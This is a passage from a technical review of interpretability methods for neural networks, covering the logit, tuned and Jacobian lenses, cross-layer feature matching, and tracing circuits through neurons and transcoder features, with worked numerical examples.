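The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words in the same coordinates as the output. Suppose that the unembedding vector for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the one for "London" is (0, 1), but that an early layer represents Paris as (0, 2) and later layers swap the two coordinates. Leaving out the rescaling, the lens gives "Paris" a logit of 0 and "London" a logit of 2, or a probability of 88%. The early layer contains the information about Paris, but the lens decodes it incorrectly. Even with the right coordinates, the lens shows only predictions for the next token, so it may miss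 a concept that the model uses only later.

The tuned lens corrects the coordinates by learning a translation for each layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) fitted the matrix A and vector b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. In the example, training could produce an A that swaps the coordinates back, and the lens would then predict Paris.

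The training target creates a different problem. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a middle layer represents France but not yet Paris. A map trained to match the final answer does better if it translates the representation of France as "Paris". The reading then shows the answer before the model has computed it and hides the intermediate step. Anthropic's researchers observed this on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, and found the tuned lens less useful for such prompts than the simpler logit lens.

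### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how changes at one layer affect the final layer, rather than fitting a map to the model's predictions. A Jacobian is a matrix of these sensitivities. If raising the second coordinate at layer 10 by 0.1 raises the third coordinate at the final layer by 0.2, the entry in row 3, column 2 is 0.2/0.1, or 2.

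A Jacobian from a single text mixes the general meaning of a direction with its particular use in that text. The researchers therefore averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all prompts and all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t.

Because t′ can be later than t, the average includes effects on words the model may output much later. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and differ in earlier layers. As *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out, J comes from the model's linear behaviour rather than from a trained decoder, so a bad reading can be evidence about the architecture.

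The J-lens can show steps that never appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readings were "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, they switched to the letters that completed the word.

The researchers also checked that some of these readings affect the answer. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens read "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest of the stream unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

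Averaging makes the lens insensitive to directions whose effect depends on the context. If strengthening a direction raises the logit of "orange" by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average effect is zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derived that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant from one token position to the next, and act the same way in different contexts. The lens might not reveal a direction that lacks these properties, even if the model uses it constantly.

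The lens also reads single tokens. If a tokeniser splits "photoperiodism", an analyst who sees only "photo" can't tell which concept it belongs to, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. The same review reports that readings from Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly show the upcoming output.

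A model can also use a property without the property's name appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. It predicted "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear among the top readings at any position. When they instead asked which part of speech came next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The absence of a property's name from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the property.

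Researchers disagree about how much the J-lens improves on the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, but less reliably. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to replicate the J-lens results on GPT-2. The original results come mainly from much larger models, so the advantage may depend on the model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, supports the central claims but describes the lens as a limited tool, useful for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour, for example.

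Part of the difficulty is noise, because some token positions contribute erratic gradients to the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which groups similar activations at each layer, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each, mostly to discard groups that give poor readings. It also changes how the gradients are calculated and filters out spurious words. In their tests it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) is a guide to the many other variants.

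### Matching dictionary features between layers

A dictionary can represent concepts that don't correspond to a word, such as the tone of a text. But researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, so feature 500 in layer 10 is unrelated to feature 500 in layer 11. To follow a concept from one layer to the next, the analyst has to decide which features in the two layers represent the same concept.

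The quickest test compares the features' directions. The analyst calculates the cosine between every pair of features from neighbouring layers and keeps the best match for each feature. This requires no text, but the layers must share coordinates. The cosine must also be higher than chance would produce. Among 16,000 random directions in a stream of 2,000 dimensions, a given feature's best match would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, although two directions with that cosine are 73 degrees apart.

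Another test compares when the features fire, which works even if the coordinates change. The analyst runs both dictionaries on the same texts and calculates the correlation between the two features' activations. This can match features that mean different things but occur together, and it can give a low score to closely related ones. For example, if a sport feature fires on 400 of 10,000 tokens, and a tennis feature in the next layer fires on 100 of those 400 and on no others, their correlation is only 0.49 when each is treated as on or off. Reporting the overlap in each direction as well helps. Here the sport feature fires on 100% of the tokens where the tennis feature fires, and the tennis feature fires on 25% of the tokens where the sport feature fires.

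The third option is to train one dictionary for all layers, so that no matching is necessary. A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation per token, shared by all the layers it covers:

f = ReLU(E₁·h₁ + E₂·h₂ + … + b)

Reconstruction of layer ℓ = Dℓ·f + cℓ.

Each feature has a separate direction in every layer, stored in the matrices D₁, D₂ and so on. If a feature's direction has length 0 in layer 1, 0.1 in layer 2 and 1.2 in layer 3, the feature mostly appears in layer 3. The direction can change from layer to layer, so a crosscoder can follow a concept whose coordinates change. But because the feature's activation f has no layer index, the same feature can't appear at layer 5 in one text and at layer 12 in another.

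A multi-layer autoencoder applies the same dictionary to each layer's vector separately, so a feature keeps one direction but has its own activation at every layer. This can show that a feature appears at different depths in different texts. However, if a concept's direction rotates between layers, the autoencoder may split it into several features, making it look as if one concept had replaced another.

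### Features that persist, change or appear

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) studied the statistical relationships between features in neighbouring layers in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They found that many features pass through from one layer to the next. Some features behave roughly like logical combinations of earlier ones, for example firing when two earlier features are both active. Others become more specialised in later layers, as in the sport and tennis example. Matching each feature to a single predecessor would accurately describe only the features that pass through.

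In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) instead matched features in successive layers by the cosine between their directions. They used the matches to build graphs of how a feature persists, changes or first appears, and then used the graphs to steer the model by strengthening or suppressing related features in several layers. Successful steering is better evidence for a match than a high cosine, because it shows that the features affect the output in related ways. A feature without a close match in the previous layer may be new, or that layer's dictionary may have missed it.

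Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one autoencoder on all layers. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information. In larger models, features were more often active at several layers.

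To check whether changing coordinates explained this result, the researchers used tuned lenses to translate every layer into comparable coordinates before training the dictionary. The overall pattern remained, so rotation is unlikely to explain most of the effect, though the tuned lens may have removed only part of any rotation. The dictionary's sparsity could also contribute. Only a few features can be active at once, so a concept that is still in the stream may drop out of the list when others become stronger.

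### From strokes to the digit 7

In image networks, the layers don't share a residual stream in this way, and concepts often build on simpler ones. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) traced this in a three-layer convolutional network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd with 99.6% accuracy. The paper defined 21 concepts at three levels: strokes, local shapes such as corners, and digits.

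The method first estimates how strongly each neuron (here a whole channel) relates to each concept. A visualisation tool produces a picture of the patterns each neuron has learned. The researchers overlay this picture on an input image and run the blend through the network, and a trained attention module scores the 21 concepts. The score for a first-layer neuron depends on the whole network's response to the blend, so it is an indirect measure of what the first layer represents.

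They then compare two neurons in adjacent layers by asking whether a concept's score in one rises and falls with another concept's score in the other. The measure is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the scores:

ρ = 1 − 6·(sum of squared rank differences) / (n·(n² − 1)).

Suppose that for five images, the score for "cornered shape" in a layer 2 neuron has the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the score for "digit 7" in a layer 3 neuron has the ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The researchers drop the sign and divide each correlation by the sum of its row, which contains all the possible next concepts:

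| From "cornered shape" to | Absolute correlation | Transition value |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 7 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Digit 4 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Digit 1 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

The method uses only each neuron's strongest concepts and leaves out transitions from a concept to itself. Because there are thousands of pairs of neurons, the researchers group similar tables and examine a typical one from each group. For images of a 7, "vertical stroke" and "curve" both lead to "cornered shape", which leads to "digit 7". To follow a chain, the method multiplies the transition values along it. If the value from "vertical stroke" to "cornered shape" were 0.5, the path to "digit 7" would contribute 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30.

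The calculation doesn't justify Mu and colleagues' interpretation of these values as probabilities that one concept turns into another. If all three correlations in the table were ten times weaker, the transition values would be the same. A correlation of −0.9, where the score for the digit 7 falls as the score for a corner rises, would count as much as one of 0.9. Correlation also has no direction, and activations in this network only move forwards. The many "backward" flows the researchers found, from a digit to a simpler shape, can therefore mean only that a complex concept in one layer correlates with a simple one in the next. The researchers suggest instead that concepts at different levels interact both ways.

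Two experiments provide more direct evidence. Brightening the corner of a 7 raised the scores for both "cornered shape" and "digit 7", which fits the proposed chain. The researchers also removed connections between neurons that the method had linked. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, after they removed nearly 30% of connections. When they removed only connections between neurons that the method had not linked, accuracy stayed near 60% even with almost 95% of them gone. The connections between linked neurons matter more, though this could also be because they join the most active neurons.

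A second network sorted ten kinds of animal into carnivores and herbivores. Removing its linked connections lowered accuracy to 40%, which the researchers consider worse than guessing and a sign of broken reasoning. The classes are split 60 to 40, so a damaged network that always chose the rarer class would also score 40%.

### Do representations drift between layers?

Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They took what a neuron adds to the stream at its own layer and added it at other layers. Many researchers had concluded from work on the tuned lens, crosscoders and multi-layer dictionaries that language models change their representations from layer to layer. If so, a neuron's write vector could mean "Dublin" to the next layer and something unrelated ten layers later.

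The two sets of results can both be right, because the representation of a subject can change a great deal between layers while each direction keeps its meaning. Suppose that "Ireland" has the direction (1, 0) and "Dublin" the direction (0, 1) at every layer. An early stream is (2, 0), and later neurons add Dublin and remove most of Ireland, which gives (0.5, 2). The cosine between the two streams is only 0.24, and a probe for Irish subjects that relies on the first coordinate would become much less accurate. This kind of change also fits the short-lived features that Lawson and colleagues found.

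Moving an output to another layer tests its meaning better than comparing directions does, because it shows how the model's later layers use the vector. Some layers could still change coordinates despite this result. An output also probably won't have exactly the same effect at every layer, because a vector inserted late has fewer layers left to act through.

The experiment was one of three that Shone and Dunlap used to answer common objections to studying neurons. They judged each neuron by what it contributes to the output as well as by what makes it fire, and used the J-lens to interpret write vectors. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare a neuron to a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Unlike with a steering vector, the context determines when and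 how strongly a neuron adds its vector.

The first objection is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, but an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. The gate is open only when this neuron's activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its write vector.

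Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. This low rate is evidence against neurons whose output is usually a confusing mixture, but it doesn't rule out neurons that contribute one concept in one text and a different one in another. The J-lens favours concepts with a single-word name and a consistent effect, so the count could also miss mixtures that include something harder to name.

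The last objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled the fact through several interpretable paths. If one path is enough to produce the answer, disabling a neuron on another will have little effect, as with the redundant neurons for "an".

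This fits Linsefors's suggestion that models store facts by combining general neurons. The "John" neuron is a good example of a general neuron, since at least two unrelated facts share it. The result is weaker evidence about rare facts, which may work differently from those the researchers traced.

### Readable but unused concepts

A model may not use a concept at every layer where a probe can read it. Because information persists in the residual stream, a probe may still detect a word's language or spelling many layers after the model last uses it. To find out whether the model uses the concept, the analyst has to change the concept's representation and measure the effect, or trace the connections that carry it to later layers.

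The layer where a concept is clearest may not be the best place to disrupt it. Henry compared removing a concept at its clearest layer with removing it just after the region where it forms. The later removal disrupted the concept more in 304 of 442 combinations of concept and model. For negation in GPT-2 XL, 59% of the original separation between negated and other texts remained after removal at the clearest layer, but only 31% remained after removal one layer later. These percentages measure how readable the concept remained, not how much the model's output depended on it. The pattern varied between model families and held in only 44.1% of the combinations for Gemma.

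Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence by splitting the representations of concepts such as "soccer" into a small part, made of up to 16 J-lens directions and typically accounting for only 6–7% of the variance, and a large part containing the rest. They then had the model think of an item from a category and name it, and tried to change its answer by swapping one part or the other for that of a new item, using changes of equal size. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large part. The large part may matter for other tasks, such as writing fluent text, but an analyst who read "soccer" from it would be reading something that had almost no effect on the answer.

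## Tracing a concept along the connections between layers

A probe or a lens can show that a concept is present at some layer, but not which units produced it or which later units use it. To find those units, an analyst follows the connections from one layer to the next. The result is a circuit, a small set of units and the weighted connections between them that together account for a particular behaviour.

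### Wheels, windows and cars

Researchers can sometimes read a circuit in an image network directly from the weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars by combining earlier neurons that detect wheels and windows. Each connection in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The car neuron's weights make it respond to windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom.

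A simplified version with invented weights shows how this works:

| Input | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the neuron uses ReLU and has a bias of −3. An upright car gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the neuron fires. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, and windows alone give at most 2 − 3 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases.

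The team found similar structure elsewhere. In the grid of weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights follow the curve's shape. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. For dog heads, the network has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, instead of simply detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. These pathways inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them.

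As a test, the researchers set the weights of a curve circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how it works. The resulting detectors behaved much like the originals, which would be unlikely if the explanation had missed something important. They still couldn't explain many of the smaller weights. Cammarata has since withdrawn the team's further claim that the next layer stores cars in dog neurons, but the explanation of the car detector doesn't depend on that claim.

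### The direct effect of one neuron on another

A transformer neuron can influence any later layer through the residual stream, so the analyst has to calculate the connections. Take a plain neuron B with read vector r and bias b. The vector x that it reads is a sum:

x = e + t + a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + …

Here e is the token's initial vector, t is everything that attention layers have added, and each a and w are the activation and write vector of an earlier neuron at the same token position. The dot product of r with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so B's pre-activation is

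r·x + b = r·e + r·t + a₁·(r·w₁) + a₂·(r·w₂) + … + b.

The direct effect of neuron 1 on B is therefore a₁·(r·w₁), its activation times the virtual weight. For example, suppose r = (0.5, 1, 0.25) and b = −1:

| Component | Adds to the stream | Direct effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vector and attention | (2, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Neuron 1: activation 3, write vector (1, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 6) | 3 |
| Neuron 2: activation 2, write vector (0, −1, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | −2 |
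| Bias | Nothing | −1 |
| Total | (5, −1, 6) | 2 |

The direct effects always add up to the pre-activation, but a neuron's direct effect doesn't always match the change in B's activation when the analyst removes that neuron. Removing neuron 1 would lower the pre-activation by 3, from 2 to −1, but if B uses ReLU, its activation would fall by only 2, from 2 to 0.

Neuron 1 can also influence B indirectly, through neurons in the layers between them. Suppose neuron 1 has a virtual weight of 0.5 to an active ReLU neuron D, and D has a virtual weight of 2 to B. Each unit of neuron 1's activation then adds another 0.5 × 2 = 1 to B's pre-activation. Neuron 1's total effect on B includes all such paths, while a graph of direct effects shows each step separately.

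### Attention, normalisation and gating

In a real transformer, if neuron 1 fires at "Dallas" and B is at the end of the prompt, an attention head has to carry the signal between them. Neuron 1's contribution to B through that head is a₁·p·(r·M·w₁), where p is the weight the head gives to "Dallas" and M is the fixed matrix the head applies to what it copies. If a₁ = 3, p = 0.4 and r·M·w₁ = 2, the contribution is 2.4. But p depends on the stream at both positions, so removing neuron 1 may also change where the head attends.

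Many models also divide the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates before each layer reads it. A neuron that adds a large vector can raise this divisor and shrink everything else in the stream, as the entropy neurons do. It can therefore affect B even if its virtual weight to B is zero.

A gated neuron multiplies its gate value by its second value, so the contributions of earlier neurons don't simply add up to its activation. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each contribute 1 to both values. Ignoring the SiLU curve, the activation is 2 × 2 = 4. Removing either neuron leaves 1 × 1 = 1, a loss of 3. The two losses total 6, which is more than the whole activation.

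### Gradient attribution and relevance patching

The simplest gradient attribution multiplies each neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The slope describes only the effect of small changes, so this method can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off. If the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a) and a = 2, the slope and the attribution are both zero, although setting a to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

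Integrated gradients averages the slope between a baseline and the actual activation. In this example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in activation, 2, gives the correct effect of 1. However, the method needs several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models.

Arora and colleagues instead use relevance patching (RelP), which another group developed at the same time. It needs one backward pass. The model runs forwards as usual, but in the backward pass RelP treats some quantities as constants:

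| Operation | Formula | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by its root mean square | The root mean square |
| SiLU | g·σ(g) | σ(g) |
| Attention | Weighted sum of the vectors it copies | The attention weights |

A gated neuron's activation then becomes s·g·u, where s is the constant σ(g). Multiplying g by u still counts the activation twice. If g = 2 and u = 3, then s = 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. The attribution through g is 2 × (0.88 × 3) = 5.28, and the attribution through u is also 5.28. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. Without this half rule, the attribution along a path through five gated layers would be 32 times too large.

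The half rule makes the attributions add up to the output, but splitting the credit equally is a convention. Setting g to zero would remove the whole 5.28, even though the rule credits g with only half of it. RelP scores therefore still need checking by ablation.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders on verb agreement

To compare different units and attribution methods, Arora and colleagues used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like" and not "likes". The researchers selected circuits with 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested them on 40 new pairs. They measured m, the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, and calculated

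faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none).

m_circuit is the value of m with every unit outside the circuit replaced by its average activation, and m_none is the value with every unit replaced. Completeness uses the same formula, except that the units inside the circuit are replaced instead of those outside it. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with every unit replaced. If m is 4.6 with only the units outside the circuit replaced and 1.4 with only those inside it replaced, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

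With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. RelP used one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Neurons also performed about as well as features in two Gemma 2 models.

These figures count a neuron at two token positions as two units. They also don't describe the whole mechanism, because the attention layers stay active in every test. RelP's advantage may be smaller for other kinds of units. RelP tied on average with the best existing method on a benchmark that scores attention heads and whole MLP layers in Llama 3.1.

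In phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the subject and the preposition were mainly in the middle layers and represented whether the noun was plural. At the last noun, the important ones were in very late layers and represented the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages.

The connections are harder to simplify than the list of neurons. The top 1,000 neurons had up to 500,000 possible connections per example. Even with direct effects, which worked better than total effects, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections for a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many to read one at a time.

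### From Dallas to Austin through dictionary features

The sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" should end with "Austin". A model could produce this answer by first identifying Texas as the state, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. Researchers have traced the answer through dictionary features in one model and through neurons in another.

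*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the method for dictionary features, called an attribution graph. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes to correct the transcoder's errors, and they keep the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their original values. The result matches the model's output exactly on that prompt.

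The graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each connection is the source's activation times a virtual weight, which includes paths through the attention heads. The connections into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each connection, divide it by the total input to its target, then add up the influence along every path to the output. For example, if "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", that path has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If "Texas" also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.40.

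The researchers then remove the nodes with the least influence. In one graph for completing an acronym, stricter pruning had this effect:

| Nodes left | Share of important inputs explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The last step is to group features that play the same role. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the researchers combined the three features into one "supernode". They grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried worked well enough.

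Newer methods automate this step. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by Arora and colleagues, measures how similar each pair of features is in its causes and in its effects, then takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, so features with similar causes but different effects rarely end up in the same group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), groups made by language models scored as well as or slightly better than human-made groups on automated tests of interpretability. These tests measure whether a group is easy to describe, which doesn't establish that its members work together.

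Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both support "say Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that operates alongside these steps.

A graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers also tested the groups in Claude itself, suppressing each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but barely affected "Texas". When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

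In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model could change its answer, but would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the new state. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a much stronger signal.

The changes in other features are weaker evidence than the changes in the answer, because the intervention covers a range of layers and its effects within that range match the graph by design. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect.

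### From Dallas to Austin through neurons

Arora and colleagues traced the same two steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without training a dictionary. They asked the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and used RelP to attribute the combined logits of its five most likely answers. They kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of this total and excluded 12 that scored highly on every task. To calculate the connections, they blocked paths through intermediate MLP layers, leaving only direct effects.

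For Dallas, this left 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing "Texas" led the model to name the capitals of other states.

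The researchers chose the 23 neurons after the earlier study had described the steps, which makes the match with the groups in Claude less impressive. Some descriptions are also loose. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The steering results are stronger evidence, though the researchers could choose the steering strength that worked for each group.

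They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions. In most cases, changing only this neuron's strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model first finds the state and then uses this neuron to help turn it into the capital.

| | Attribution graph | Neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
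| Units | Cross-layer transcoder features | MLP neurons |
| Extra training | A transcoder with 30 million features | None |
| Pruning | By influence along all paths to the output | By share of the top five logits |
| Grouping | By hand | By hand, from 23 of 257 neurons |
| Main test | Swapping "Texas" for "California" | Scaling each group's activations |

The two traces support the same explanation, so the two steps are unlikely to be an artefact of one kind of unit. The traces don't show which kind of unit is better, because they come from different models. Ameisen and colleagues compared units within one model and found that transcoders gave better graphs than neurons. But they chose the neurons by activation and, as Arora and colleagues point out, never tried choosing them by attribution.

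Cross-layer transcoders also make graphs shorter. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained on each layer separately produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides another pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforce each other. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the graph misrepresents how the model's layers work.

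### Transcoder features that match single neurons

The choice between neurons and transcoder features may matter less than it seems, because many features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They treated each pole of a gated neuron as a separate unit. When such a neuron is strongly active, its positive pole responds mainly to the sum of its two read vectors, and its negative pole to their difference. They counted a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

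Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but fired more than ten times as often as other features. In late layers, their share of all activations rose from 58% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 83% in the largest. For all but one transcoder, they also made up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. They were much less common in early layers.

To find out which features are stable, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random starting weights:

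| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

In the largest transcoder, about 91% of neuron features reappeared in the second run, compared with about 1% of the other features. The other features also did little to reproduce how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. The cosine between the transcoder's response and the layer's was about 0.3, both for the full transcoder and for the neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for the other features.

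The rest of the dictionary may still be useful. Even in the largest transcoder, about half of the features that reappeared were not neuron features. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, there was a transcoder feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, but this was almost never true of a single neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active in layer 22. The transcoder combined several neurons at a time into clearer features for the colour.

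Shabalin and Piotrowski focused on strong activations and found neurons harder to interpret when they included weaker ones. Their main results come from transcoders that each cover one layer. In a preliminary test of two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote more to later layers tended to match neurons less well, so it is unclear how many features in Anthropic's graphs are copies of neurons.

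### Agreement circuits over training

During training, one circuit for a task can replace another without any obvious change in the model's behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten copies of Pythia-410M. The models had to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B got both sentences right for 99% of pairs, and the smaller models' median was 97%.

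The researchers ranked the neurons at the subject with RelP and counted how many they needed to control at least half of the agreement effect. In most models, this number fell for roughly the first half of training and then levelled off. The decline wasn't always steady. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 by step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, the count rose sharply when training became unstable.

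The path between the subject and the verb also changed during training. In Pythia-1B, two attention heads in layer 15 carried most of the information early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 was the most important. Many of the same neurons remained involved and gradually shifted to the new head. None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

Yao and colleagues then reduced the final circuit in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and the head in layer 13. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plurals and amplify the signal. The head carries it to the end of the prompt, where eight more neurons act on the choice of verb, some of them opposing the correct form. The researchers scored the circuit with two interventions on G, the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one:

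- **Necessity:** Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowered G from 3.48 to 0.76, which is 78% of the way to zero.
- **Sufficiency:** Swapping the subject between singular and plural changes G from 3.48 to −3.48. Leaving the subject alone and swapping only the circuit's activations changed G to −2.29, which is 83% of the full change.

Sufficiency here means that the circuit can switch the answer while the rest of the model keeps working, which is easier than preserving the answer without the other neurons. For comparison, intervening on the head and all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the chosen layers and positions scored 83% and 88%. The circuit also worked on Wikipedia sentences, scoring 73% and 82%, but failed when the researchers added an adverb to the end of the prompt.

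The 18 neurons in Pythia and the 200 in Llama aren't directly comparable. The Pythia circuit covers only the main route, and the researchers chose some of its neurons by hand, whereas the Llama circuit includes neurons at every position and comes closer to reproducing the full effect. But the Pythia circuit is easier to explain, because each part has a recognisable role.

### What a trace leaves out

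Part of any attribution graph remains unexplained. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%, which the graph includes only as error nodes, and analysts can't examine what causes these nodes or what they mean. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. They could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace where these came from. Neuron circuits have no error nodes, but they omit every neuron below the threshold.

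Both methods also take the attention weights as given. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", but not that the head attended to "Sally" because the word followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects the answer "B" to option B but doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Anthropic has since extended the graphs to trace why heads attend where they do, though many questions about attention remain open.

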